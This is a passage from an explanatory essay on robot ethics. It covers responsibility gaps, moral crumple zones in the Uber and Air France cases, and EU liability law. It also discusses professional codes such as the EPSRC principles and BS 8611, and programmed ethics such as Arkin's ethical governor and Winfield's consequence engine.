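Sparrow's case against blaming the machine is better. Punishment requires an offender who can suffer, and nobody thinks that scrapping a robot would make it suffer in a way that matters morally. If a robot could suffer in that way, losing it would be as bad as losing a soldier, and the army would lose its reason for sending a machine. Companies cannot suffer either, and courts still fine them, but a fine hurts owners and managers, who can then change what the company does.

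The argument also depends on the premise that somebody must be responsible for deaths in war. Sparrow bases this premise on respect. He argues that killing enemies without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault and objects only to weapons for which this is typical. A weapon would therefore pass his test if most of the crimes involving it could be traced to somebody's carelessness. He also says that existing weapons are still comparable to artillery, so his conclusion applies only to more autonomous ones.

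### Whether there is a gap at all

The simplest answer is that the people who chose to use the machine are responsible for what follows. John Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, discusses the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's version of this argument, in which hospital managers let a machine decide how to divide money between treatments. The managers would have been responsible for the result if they had decided themselves, and Di Nucci sees no reason why delegating should change that. Danaher answers that a person can be blameless for appointing an arbitrator who then makes a questionable decision. Both seem to be right. The managers remain responsible for choosing the machine and keeping it running, but how much blame they deserve for a bad result depends on what they could have found out beforehand.

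Daniel Tigard, another philosopher Danaher discusses, thinks the whole problem is confused. He argues that either some human can be held responsible, so there is no gap, or nobody can, and it is a mistake to demand that somebody be. This reasoning fits deaths from lightning, for which nobody is responsible. Machines differ because companies sell them, and it seems reasonable to ask a company to make sure that somebody will answer for the machine it sells. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, connect the wider debate to an older one about how much feelings such as resentment should count in deciding who is responsible.

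Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that "responsibility" covers several things, and that each can go missing separately:

- Culpability is missing when nobody deserves blame for an avoidable harm.
- Moral accountability is missing when people cannot explain their own decisions to one another. A doctor, for example, may be unable to tell a patient why her software found a tumour.
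- Public accountability is missing when officials cannot explain a decision to citizens, perhaps because a private contractor won't disclose how its benefits software works.
- Active responsibility is missing when the people who make or use a machine don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the skill or motivation to fulfil it.

Large organisations had such gaps in responsibility long before machines could learn, because many people each contribute a little to a bad result. The distinctions also help explain the Cruise crash. Engineers could explain what the software had done, but public accountability broke down because staff didn't mention in most of their first briefings that the car had dragged a pedestrian.

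The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that there is a culpability gap but think society can live with it. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Simpson and Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. They would accept such failures from robots that lower the total risk, keep the risk to each person small and fail as rarely as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has settled what reasonable care means for these machines, and that engineers should not settle it alone. They cite English medical negligence cases, in which courts no longer rely only on the profession's own opinion of its standards.

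Danaher goes further and welcomes some responsibility gaps. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which every option wrongs somebody, as when a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who need it. Whoever chooses may feel guilty and be blamed, whatever they decide. A machine would not suffer from making the choice, but giving it the decision spares people only if nobody then blames a human instead. Danaher limits the proposal to tragic choices and to systems that have proved reliable.

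The crashes in Tempe and San Francisco involved no such dilemma, so Danaher's argument doesn't excuse anyone for them. Even in the ventilator case, somebody has to decide what the machine should prioritize. Danaher may be right that nobody deserves punishment for the outcome, but the hospital still owes both families an explanation of the rule it used.

### The moral crumple zone

In practice, blame for an accident often falls on whoever was nearest. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who has limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by collapsing in a crash.

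One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the automation handed control to the pilots, two of whom had spent most of their flying hours monitoring aircraft that largely flew themselves. One pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. At one point the nose was so high that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning, so the warning came back whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. American headlines focused on the pilots' mistakes, although Airbus had already begun replacing the sensors on other aircraft.

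Operators don't always get the blame. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. By the time the accidents became public, months of investigation had traced them to the software, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish suggests that operators are more likely to become "crumple zones", taking the blame for a system's failure, when an accident becomes widely known immediately.

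Within days of the Tempe crash, the police chief said Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Prosecutors later declined to charge the company but charged the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation, according to the Superior Court of Arizona's *Sentencing Order* (2023).

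The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. The defence argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by removing the second employee from the car. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, her lawyers also disputed that she had been watching television. They said the show was playing on her own phone, on the passenger seat, while she looked at a messaging program for Uber staff on her work phone.

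Vasquez is only partly an example of a crumple zone. The Air France pilots were struggling with misleading signals, whereas she had working brakes and was not looking at the road. She deserves some of the blame, but that doesn't reduce anyone else's. The managers who cut the second operator and approved the one-second pause in braking had more control over the risk than she did and far more time to think about it. Vasquez was punished, but no criminal trial examined the managers' decisions. Uber had settled with relatives of the victim, Elaine Herzberg, within two weeks of the crash.

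### Who pays

Fault liability makes people pay for harm that their carelessness caused. Strict liability makes them pay even if they were careful, so it can compensate a victim when nobody is to blame.

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider treating the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they caused. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in 2018, arguing that it greatly overrated what robots could do. Critics also feared that it would let manufacturers escape responsibility. Companies are legal persons too, but they own assets and people run them. A robot would have only the money somebody gave it, and if the maker has to supply that money, it is simpler to make the maker or its insurer liable. Personhood would mainly change the result if it limited the maker's liability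 to the amount the maker had paid in, which would be bad for victims. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that personhood could also draw attention away from the duty of designers and users to prevent harm.

The Commission did not adopt electronic personality. In 2022 it proposed an AI liability directive to make fault claims easier, partly by letting courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

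The reform of product liability did pass, and the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) set that date, which is one day earlier than in the original text. Product Law Perspective (2026) explains that older products stay under the previous rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones.

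The directive counts software as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, but not that the maker was careless. In judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after sale, but not if the defect comes from software, or from a missing safety update, that is still within its control. Being able to supply updates counts as control.

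If Matthias's robot dog went on sale in the EU in January 2027 and its maker could still update it, the maker probably could not escape liability by saying that the dog had developed the gallop at home. The maker could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That would be hard to maintain about a robot that changes its gait around children, though courts have yet to apply the new rules. Matthias also imagined a learning lift that makes an executive wait half an hour and miss an expensive meeting. The directive would not help the executive, because it covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data but not a missed deal on its own.

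The rules of proof should help people who cannot see inside a machine. If a case is too technically complex for an injured person to prove, the court must presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, once she shows that this is likely. It must also presume a defect if the company fails to hand over relevant evidence. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. A carmaker cannot reduce what it owes a pedestrian by blaming an inattentive driver, so a moral crumple zone does not protect it from her claim. A court may reduce the amount if the pedestrian herself was at fault.

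A careful maker whose product had an undiscoverable defect may still owe the people it harmed nothing, which is close to the case that worried Matthias. The directive allows, but doesn't require, governments to set up compensation schemes for these victims.

### Limits or liability

Lawmakers can decide before a robot goes on sale that its maker will pay for any harm it causes, and the maker can insure against that cost. If the responsibility gap were only about money, this would close it without restricting what robots may do.

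Liability also gives makers a reason to be careful, but not always a strong one. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that some companies can easily afford to pay, and a small company may go bankrupt before it has compensated everyone. Money also can't bring back a pedestrian who has been killed. These are good reasons to limit dangerous machines in advance, but they don't depend on whether people agree about who is to blame.

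Banning a machine because nobody would be to blame for its accidents could lead to more deaths. Suppose human drivers in a town kill ten people a year and someone can be blamed each time, while driverless cars would kill one person a year with nobody to blame. Keeping the human drivers would mean nine more deaths a year. This example only partly undermines Sparrow's argument, which concerns deliberate killing. When an army sets out to kill people, it matters who decided that a particular person should die, even if fewer people die overall.

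For civilian robots, the responsibility gap supports more modest constraints. A machine should keep records that let outsiders reconstruct what it did. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also want every significant action of a system to be traceable to at least one person who understands its abilities and limits and knows that she may have to answer for it. That person also needs the power to change or stop the machine, or she becomes another crumple zone, blamed for what she could not control. In the Tempe case, only the person in the car was prosecuted, although people elsewhere could have changed the braking rules. Uber could easily have named one of them as responsible in advance.

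## Roboethics: codes for the people who make robots

Roboticists, research funders and standards bodies have been writing professional codes for robotics since 2004. One precaution in these codes is to decide in advance who will be accountable for a robot. Most of the codes are voluntary, so they matter only if someone changes a design or a working practice because of them.

### Sanremo and the European roadmap

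The Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio coined the word "roboethics" in 2002 and presented it in January 2004 at a symposium in Sanremo, where philosophers, lawyers and social scientists debated with roboticists for two days. In *The Birth of Roboethics*, Veruggio (2005) wanted roboticists to address ethics earlier than nuclear physicists and genetic engineers had. Scientists in those fields had done so only after dramatic events shocked the public, and people in many countries had then demanded a halt or strict controls.

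The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui identified three attitudes in the debate. Some roboticists considered their work purely technical and saw no social or moral responsibility in it. Others cared about short-term questions, such as whether a robot respects social conventions or helps elderly people. A third group thought about long-term effects, such as the gap between rich and poor countries, and wondered whether rich countries should develop robots differently so that poor ones would benefit more. Veruggio does not say how many people held each attitude, and people with no interest in ethics were probably rarer at an ethics symposium than in the profession. A later questionnaire study, *Integrative Robo-Ethics*, found that robotics researchers did care about the ethics of their work and supported policies on it, but thought that policy makers misunderstood robotics.

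The European Robotics Research Network, EURON, paid for a follow-up project, and more than 50 people contributed to the resulting roadmap. The roadmap (EURON, 2006) covered only about the next ten years and set aside questions such as whether robots might become conscious. It warned that robots that learn could behave in ways their designers cannot predict. For humanoid robots, it recommended that operators be able to limit a robot's autonomy when nobody can guarantee its correct behaviour. It also recommended that each robot carry a recorder like an aircraft's black box and an identification number like a car's.

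The roadmap also states that robotics "has not yet been affected by practical ethical cases", although robots had by then killed workers in Michigan and Japan. The contributors seem to have regarded such deaths as a matter for engineers, since the only problems they listed for industrial robots were job losses and "technical dependability". Their list omits a robot maker's most basic duty to the people near the machine, which is not to injure them.

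### Rules for roboticists instead of robots

EURON's contributors chose to study the ethics of designers, makers and users rather than an artificial ethics for robots. The reason, according to Veruggio (2015), is that robots are tools, unaware of their creators' choices, so the creators bear the moral responsibility for what the robots do. He would count a robot as a moral agent only if it had a conscience and could choose its actions with a full understanding of their consequences, and he treats such a robot as hypothetical.

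Isaac Asimov's fictional laws are instructions to robots. The first forbids a robot to injure a person or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The second requires it to obey people unless that would break the first law, and the third requires it to protect itself unless that would break either of the first two. In 2009 Robin Murphy and David Woods proposed replacements, which Robohub reprints. Their first law forbids people to deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. Their other two laws are still instructions to robots.

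In September 2010 Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and its arts and humanities counterpart held a retreat for people from technology, industry, law, the arts and social science. The group drafted five principles for people rather than laws for robots. Winfield (2011), one of the drafters, described them as moral precepts for researchers, designers, manufacturers, suppliers and maintainers. In *Principles of robotics*, Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017) explain why they did not simply adapt Asimov's laws. They argue that a robot cannot know every way in which a person might come to harm, that even people get confused about what instructions mean and, above all, that the law should apply to the humans who design and use robots. Bryson (2016) writes in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* that the group intended the first three principles to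 correct Asimov's three laws.

The first principle is that nobody should design a robot whose only or main purpose is to kill or injure people, except for national security. This is easier to follow than Asimov's law, because a designer only has to know what the robot is for, while Asimov's robot has to recognise harm as it happens. But the principle also covers much less, leaving out accidents and failures to rescue someone, and allowing military robots that Asimov's law would forbid. The arm at Ford, Uber's test car and the Cruise taxi would all have satisfied it, because nobody designed them to hurt people.

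Under the second principle, humans are the responsible agents and should design and operate robots to comply, as far as is practicable, with existing law and fundamental rights, including privacy. Asimov's robots must obey people, but under this principle a customer's wishes don't override the law. The drafters give the example of a robot that records a vulnerable patient day and night and sends the data to a hospital. The data may be medically useful, but the designer has to weigh that against her privacy and her right to refuse treatment.

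The third principle treats robots as products, which makers should design using processes that assure safety and security. Asimov's third law, by contrast, has the robot protect itself. The drafters deleted a phrase that would have allowed owners or manufacturers to build in self-defence, so a robot should not give a thief an electric shock. The third principle is the only one of the five that deals directly with unintended behaviour, since it covers injuries whatever the robot is for. However, it relies on product testing, whose limits are disputed for machines that learn. Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, adds that safety also depends on where and how people use a robot.

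Under the fourth principle, which has no counterpart in Asimov's laws, makers should not design robots deceptively to exploit vulnerable users, and a robot's machine nature should be transparent. For example, a company could sell a companion robot to a lonely man and then charge him for things the robot supposedly needs. Bryson recalls that the academics in the group were strikingly unanimous that robots' charisma was the greatest moral hazard, partly because companies and governments could present a robot as responsible in their place. The group found this principle the hardest to word, and settled on letting a robot give an impression of intelligence as long as people can find out what it really is.

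The last principle is that people should be able to find out who is legally responsible for any robot. The drafters suggested a register like the one for cars. If a delivery robot knocks someone over and drives off, the victim could at least use its number to find out whom to contact. The drafters also state that a human will be to blame when a robot malfunctions and causes damage, which Andreas Matthias denied. The principle works even if he is right, because strict liability doesn't depend on blame.

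Cheng and Robinson (2017) criticise the five rules as overlapping and probably insufficient for future robots. The rules do overlap, since the second and fifth both rest on human responsibility. But a great advantage of addressing the maker rather than the robot is that the maker has more time. Cruise's engineers had months to consider what a taxi should do with a person underneath it, while the taxi responded in a fraction of a second. The disadvantage is that a maker can ignore a principle, whereas a rule in the software runs whenever the software recognises the situation.

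### What the other frameworks ask for

In February 2004, a few weeks after Sanremo, participants at a robot fair in Fukuoka, Japan, signed a World Robot Declaration. It predicts that the next generation of robots will be partners to human beings, assist them physically and psychologically, and contribute to a safe and peaceful society, but these predictions do not bind anyone. The practical part calls for standards and for public organisations to introduce robots, partly so that the public will accept them.

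South Korea's government was drawing up a robot ethics charter by 2007. Veruggio, interviewed at the time in *Model behaviour*, welcomed the plan but expected it to take a long time, because a charter should contain answers and roboethics was still identifying the questions. A 2008 South Korean law allowed the government to issue a charter for developers, makers and users.

The British Standards Institution (BSI) published BS 8611, a guide to assessing the ethical risks of robots, in 2016. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an international professional body, has produced a series of standards numbered from 7000. The AI Standards Hub describes IEEE 7000 as a set of processes for considering ethical values from the first concept onwards, and IEEE 7001 as setting levels of transparency that a tester can measure. IEEE 7009 covers fail-safe mechanisms and, according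 to StandICT.eu's *IEEE P7014*, includes procedures for testing and certifying how safely a system fails, on a scale from weak to strong.

The computer scientist Virginia Dignum has proposed three categories that help to sort these documents. Ethics *by* design means giving a machine some ability to reason about ethics. Ethics *in* design means the methods engineers use to analyse a system's ethical effects. Ethics *for* design means the codes, standards and certificates that govern the conduct of developers and users. Every standard is formally ethics *for* design, so the table sorts the standards by what engineers must do to follow them.

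| Framework | What it asks for | Ethics by, in or for design |
|---|---|---|
| Fukuoka declaration (2004) | Standards and wider adoption, but no particular conduct | None |
| South Korean charter (in preparation by 2007) | Ethical conduct by developers, makers and users | For |
| EPSRC principles (2010) | Five duties for people who design, sell and use robots | For |
| BS 8611 (2016, new edition 2023) | A risk assessment covering ethical harms | In |
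| IEEE 7000 (2021) | A process for considering values during design | In |
| IEEE 7001 (2021) | Transparency that a tester can measure | In |
| IEEE 7009 (2024) | Fail-safe mechanisms and tests of how well they work | In |

None of these documents mainly calls for a robot that reasons about ethics. A simple built-in limit, such as a cap on a robot arm's speed, has no obvious place in Dignum's distinction, because it involves no moral reasoning and is neither a method of analysis nor a code of conduct.

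### A care robot under BS 8611

BS 8611 adapts the method engineers already use for physical safety, in which they identify hazards, judge how likely and serious the harm is, and decide how to reduce it. *RoboTed* (Winfield and Winkle, 2020) reports that the standard defines ethical harm broadly enough to include likely damage to people's psychological well-being, society or the environment. An ethical hazard is anything that could cause such harm. The 2016 edition lists 20 hazards and risks in four groups (societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental), with suggested mitigations and ways of checking them.

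Suppose a robot reminds a woman of 80, who lives alone, to take her heart tablets. It also suggests stretching exercises when she has been sitting still for a long time. Addiction to robots is on the standard's list, and when BSI launched the guide its head of manufacturing named over-dependence as a hazard, according to FMLink's *BSI standard tackles ethical hazards of robots*. An assessment of that hazard might look like this:

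| People at risk | Hazard | Mitigation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient | She stops keeping track of her tablets | The robot waits ten minutes so that she can remember by herself | Count the doses she takes without a prompt, month by month |
| The patient | She becomes attached and is distressed when the robot breaks | The robot never suggests that it has feelings, and a nurse has a plan for breakdowns | Interview her before the trial, during it and after a planned absence of the robot |
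| Her family | They visit less because they trust the robot to watch over her | The seller does not present it as a substitute for visits | Compare the number of visits before and after it arrives |

BS 8611 lists hazards but doesn't tell a design team how to discover which ones apply. *X-HAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism and proposes a method borrowed from safety engineering. A group applies guide words such as "more", "late", "opposite" and "never" to each of the robot's functions. With the tablet reminder, "never" leads the group to ask what happens on a day when no reminder comes. A woman who has kept up her own routine will probably take her tablets anyway, but one who depends on the robot may miss them, so a minor software fault could endanger her heart.

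Learning could make things worse. If the robot adjusts its timing to maximise the number of tablets she takes after a reminder, it might learn to speak before she has had a chance to remember. BSI recommends that designers and operators be able to identify such changes in each robot, since robots that were identical when new may learn to act differently.

Menon and colleagues tried their method with five university researchers and 13 pupils at a girls' school. Together, the groups found three hazards missing from BS 8611, including "erosion of confidence", in which a user begins to doubt her own feelings because the robot keeps telling her what she wants. Three quarters of the participants who answered the question thought they would have missed at least one hazard without the guide words. No group worked without the guide words for comparison, and the participants were not the frail older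 people who would use such a robot.

Mitigations can fail too. A University of York paper on robots in social care warns that users may ignore a robot's prompts or switch it off if it loses its "social credibility". Sometimes the right mitigation is to remove a function. Winfield and Winkle assessed an imaginary robot teddy bear that let parents watch and listen to their child remotely. They judged the danger that parents would rely on it so serious that they recommended dropping the feature. But a real company that did this would give up something it could advertise.

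The trade website MachineBuilding.net reports a general principle in *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017) that a robot's ethical risk should be no higher than that of a human doing the same thing. To judge whether a patient depends too much on a robot, assessors should therefore compare it with a nurse who reminds her every morning, since she may come to rely on the nurse too. That is sensible, but it requires a way of measuring dependence.

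Research on older users shows how hard that is. In *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020) had people in two retirement villages meet a robot eight times over four weeks, and analysed the answers of 14 of them. Attachment ranged from low to medium and did not appear to grow over time. But these were healthy people having short lessons with a robot, and someone with dementia who lives with one for years might react very differently. In *A new perspective on robot ethics*, van Maris, Zook and Dogramadzi (2021) concluded from the same research that there appear to be no adequate tools for judging the ethical impact of long-term contact between older adults and social robots. The last column of the table is therefore the weakest part of the assessment.

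### Whether the codes change anything

The codes have influenced other codes. BSI drew on the EPSRC principles for its BS 8611 guidelines, and the European Parliament attached a code for robotics engineers to its 2017 resolution on robots. The worry about fake emotions has also returned. In February, IEEE (2026) approved IEEE 7014.1, a recommended practice for AI products marketed as companions or assistants. The Emotional AI Lab, which supported the work, summarises one of the practice's points as "AI performs care, it doesn't feel it", and another as a ban on exploiting users' emotions.

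Effects on actual robots are harder to find. McGinn and colleagues describe a European hospital that was introducing a disinfection robot into its radiology department. The team first used a planning tool called an ethics canvas to develop eight measures to reduce harm. It then applied the BS 8611 method, identified nine high-likelihood risks and proposed eight new measures, though a second look by any method might have found something new. The study did not establish whether the assessment reduced harm to patients or staff.

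Critics call such codes vague and point out that nobody enforces them. The EPSRC principles are vague enough that two honest engineers could disagree about whether a robot's smile exploits a lonely user, and the fourth principle would not settle the matter. The drafters wanted to inform debate and said they were not writing hard-and-fast laws. BS 8611, which cost non-members of BSI £158 in 2017, is more detailed, but BSI describes it as guidance and does not allow anyone to claim compliance with it. BSI also conceded in *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices*, when it proposed the revision, that the suggested mitigations might not be enough in every scenario.

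Roboticists also have a professional interest in keeping the public's trust. Alongside the principles, the EPSRC group issued seven messages to roboticists, including "bad practice hurts us all". The drafters feared ending up like the scientists working on genetically modified crops, whom they thought the public no longer believed. Wanting to keep the public's trust is a good reason to behave well, but good publicity can also preserve that trust.

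Defenders of standards reply that voluntary standards can gain force later through laws and purchasing. A court may consult a standard to decide what a careful maker would have done, and a public buyer can write one into a contract. IEEE now has a standard for buying AI and automated decision systems, IEEE 3119-2025, listed in IEEE's *PARs Under Development*. A hospital cannot ask for compliance with BS 8611, but it could refuse to buy a care robot unless the maker hands over its ethical risk assessment and the results of user trials. IEEE 7001 and 7009 suit contracts better, because a buyer can demand a particular level and have it tested. But a robot that is transparent and stops safely could still leave its user dependent on it.

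Some of these documents have kept up with robotics better than others. BSI replaced *Robots and robotic devices* (2016) with a new edition in March 2023, and says that it updated the table of hazards, the ethical guidelines and the verification clause to help users identify risks (BSI, 2023). The EPSRC drafters called their principles a "living document", but republished them in 2017 with only minor corrections to grammar and consistency. IEEE is still adding to its series.

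Purchasing rules may matter most for the roboticists Cerqui described as seeing their work as purely technical, because they read customers' specifications but have little reason to read a code of ethics.

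## Rules programmed into the robot, from Asimov's laws to working prototypes

Some researchers have tried to write ethical rules into a robot's software instead of writing codes of conduct for roboticists. The idea comes from science fiction, and the first story to set out all three of Isaac Asimov's laws is about a robot in which they go wrong.

### Why Speedy ran in circles

In Asimov's *Runaround* (1942), two engineers on Mercury will die unless they get selenium to repair the equipment that protects them from the sun. One of them sends a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a pool 17 miles away. Five hours later Speedy has not returned and is circling the pool, reciting Gilbert and Sullivan.

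The wording of Speedy's three built-in laws strictly ranks protecting people first, obeying orders second and protecting the robot itself third. In Speedy's brain, however, each law produces a "potential", a push of a certain strength, and the strongest push determines what Speedy does. Gas near the pool corrodes iron, so the Third Law pushes Speedy away more strongly the closer it gets. The manufacturer made this law unusually strong because Speedy was expensive. The Second Law pulls Speedy towards the pool only weakly, because the engineer gave the order casually.

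Asimov gives no figures, but invented ones show how this works. Suppose the order pulls Speedy towards the pool with a constant strength of 2, and the danger pushes back with a strength of 10/r, where r is the distance from the pool in metres. At 10 metres the push is 1, so Speedy advances, and at 2 metres it is 5, so Speedy retreats. The two forces are equal when 10/r = 2, which gives r = 5. They balance at every point 5 metres from the pool, so Speedy runs round it in a circle.

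The engineers try to increase the danger by throwing down oxalic acid, which breaks down in the heat and releases more of the corrosive gas. If this doubles the push to 20/r, the balance point moves out from 5 metres to 10, then returns to 5 as the gas drifts away. A firmer order, with a strength of 5, would have moved it in to 2 metres. Changing the strength of the push or the order only changes the size of the circle, unless the order is strong enough to take Speedy all the way to the edge of the pool.

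The fault lies in weighing laws against each other when they were meant to be ranked. Under a strict ranking, any order would outrank any danger to the robot, so there would be no balance point and Speedy would have gone straight to the pool.

Strict ranking is a problem too, because it would send an expensive robot into corrosive gas for the most trivial errand. Speedy might have broken down before bringing anything back. Returning to report the gas would have been more sensible, but none of the three laws requires it.

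Finally one of the engineers, Powell, walks out into the deadly sunlight, and Speedy rescues him because the First Law overrides the other two. The First Law should have applied from the beginning, since both men needed the selenium to survive, but nobody mentioned this when giving the order. Even a perfect ranking of the laws can't protect people from a danger the robot doesn't know about.

### Arkin's ethical governor

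The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed a system for armed robots in which nothing can outweigh a prohibition. The US Army funded the work, and he hoped such robots might eventually fight more humanely than human soldiers. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, describes this "ethical governor" as a largely bolt-on component between the software that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out. They named it after James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines running within safe limits.

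It works in these steps:

1. The robot's ordinary controller proposes an attack.
2. The governor converts sensor readings and mission data into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is near a medical facility".
3. It checks that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. If not, the robot holds fire and can try to get a better view.
4. It checks the prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. A single violation blocks the attack.
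5. It checks the obligations, which come from the rules of engagement. Unless at least one requires force, the robot does not fire.
6. It searches through weapons, firing patterns and release positions for a combination likely to destroy the target with little harm to civilians. If the harm would still be out of proportion to the target's military importance, it blocks the attack.
7. It either lets the attack go ahead or blocks it. After a block, it gives the reason to the planning software and the human operator.

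In logical notation, the robot may fire only if

D ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ … ∨ Fₘ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ) ∧ P

where D means that the robot has identified the target, each F is a prohibition that the attack would violate, each O is an obligation to use force, and P means that the harm is proportionate. If any F is true, the whole expression is false, however valuable the target. Only P involves weighing one thing against another, and the governor considers it last.

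Arkin and colleagues tested the governor in simulation. In one scenario, an unmanned aircraft finds enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a zone where it has permission to attack. Its ordinary controller proposes an attack, as it does for any enemy it identifies. The governor blocks the attack because the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, which one of its prohibitions protects, and reports the reason.

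That veto requires the governor to have correct information about whether the people are soldiers, whether the land is a cemetery, and how close counts as "near". In a simulation, programmers can supply this information. The prohibition also protected the mourners only because of where they were standing. If they had been carrying the coffin along a road a mile away, their safety would have depended on another rule or on the proportionality test.

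Arkin and his co-authors assumed that robots would be able to identify targets accurately and report a level of certainty for each identification. They conceded that this was beyond the state of the art in most situations, but expected better sensors and faster processing to make it possible.

Andreas Matthias, who described the responsibility gap, objected that the rules are often unclear. Rules of engagement for Kosovo allowed soldiers to open fire on someone about to endanger life if there was no other way to prevent it. A robot would have to judge what a stranger intends to turn that into a true-or-false statement. Matthias also noted that the military can override the governor when it considers the need great enough, and thought "ethical advisor" would be a more accurate name.

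The ethical adaptor deals with mistakes the governor fails to prevent. After each attack, it compares the actual damage with the governor's estimate. If the damage is significantly worse, the adaptor raises a number called "guilt", which cannot fall during a mission unless an operator intervenes. As the number rises, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive. At the maximum, it cannot fire at all until people have reviewed what happened.

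In one simulated attack, a bomb unexpectedly killed two civilians and damaged a building. Using weights that the researchers call arbitrary, the adaptor counted 2 points for the deaths, 50 because they exceeded what the target's importance allowed, and 25 for the building. It then multiplied the total of 77 by 0.75, a factor based on the mission's importance, to get about 58 out of 100. A more important mission would have a lower factor, so the same deaths would restrict the robot less. That is hard to defend if the point is to stop a weapon that keeps misjudging its targets. The adaptor does have an advantage over the governor, because it can use reports from people on the ground, as it did for the two deaths, and so doesn't rely entirely on the robot's own view of the scene.

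*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) returns to this idea. It proposes judging a machine's behaviour over time instead of one action at a time, and calls the running total of deviations "mechanical guilt".

### A robot that predicts consequences

Arkin's governor mostly compares actions with written rules. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) describe one they built that predicts the consequences of each action. Their "consequence engine" runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller, simulates each action the robot could take next, and scores the danger to the robot and anyone nearby from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

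In their example, a robot and a woman are both near a hole, and she is walking towards it.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to woman | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | She falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into her before she reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | She falls in |

If the woman is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule selects the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise it selects the action that is least dangerous to her. Here the robot moves ahead and to the right, and collides with her on purpose.

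This rule ranks the woman's safety above the robot's instead of weighing one against the other. A robot that added the two scores would get 10, 20, 8 and 10, and make the same choice. But if the collision's danger to the robot were scored at 7, its total would rise to 11, and a robot that added scores would let her fall. But the ranking can produce absurd results. If driving into the hole lowered the woman's danger score from 1 to 0.9, the rule would make the robot do it.

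According to Robohub, the engine only blocks bad actions and does not tell the robot what to do. But in this example it blocks three of the four actions, which effectively orders the robot to take the remaining one.

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on small wheeled robots in an arena measuring 2.2 by 1.8 metres, with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. One robot, called A, had the engine. Other robots stood in for people and ran a simple program that made them drive forward and avoid obstacles, but they could not detect the hole. Every half second, the engine simulated the next ten seconds for each of A's possible actions. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could cover 300 seconds in each half second, enough to test about 30 actions.

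They ran three sets of trials:

- With no other robot present, A avoided the hole every time.
- With one robot heading for the hole, A rescued it in every run. It drove into the other robot's path, and the other robot's obstacle avoidance turned it away from the hole.
- With two robots heading for the hole from equal distances, A rescued at least one in about 58% of 33 runs and both in 9%. This works out at both in three runs, one in 16 and neither in 14.

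In one of the failures, the engine favoured neither robot, so A tried to reach both at once and was too late for either. Something similar had happened to Speedy. To handle 30 actions, the researchers had replaced the simple table with a sum of attractions, one towards A's destination and a stronger one towards any robot in danger, so two robots in equal danger attracted A equally. A's successes were due to noise, because the robots never started at exactly the same place and time and the engine sometimes detected one danger slightly before the other.

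A rule such as "save the one on the left" would have decided whom the robot saved. Winfield and his co-authors deliberately left such a rule out because they thought somebody should choose it for ethical reasons, not for engineering convenience. That is reasonable in a laboratory. But people who disagree about whom to save would nearly all rather save either one than neither, so even a random choice would probably have been better. A company that sold a robot without a rule for this situation would be making a bad choice by default.

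The engine also had unusually good information. An external tracking system supplied the position of every robot, and the programmers had put the layout of the arena into the simulation, so A could not have responded if someone had moved the hole. The engine predicted that the other robots would keep moving in a straight line, which was nearly correct. People are less predictable, and a person who sees a robot rushing towards them might step backwards into the hole.

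### The same robot with one line changed

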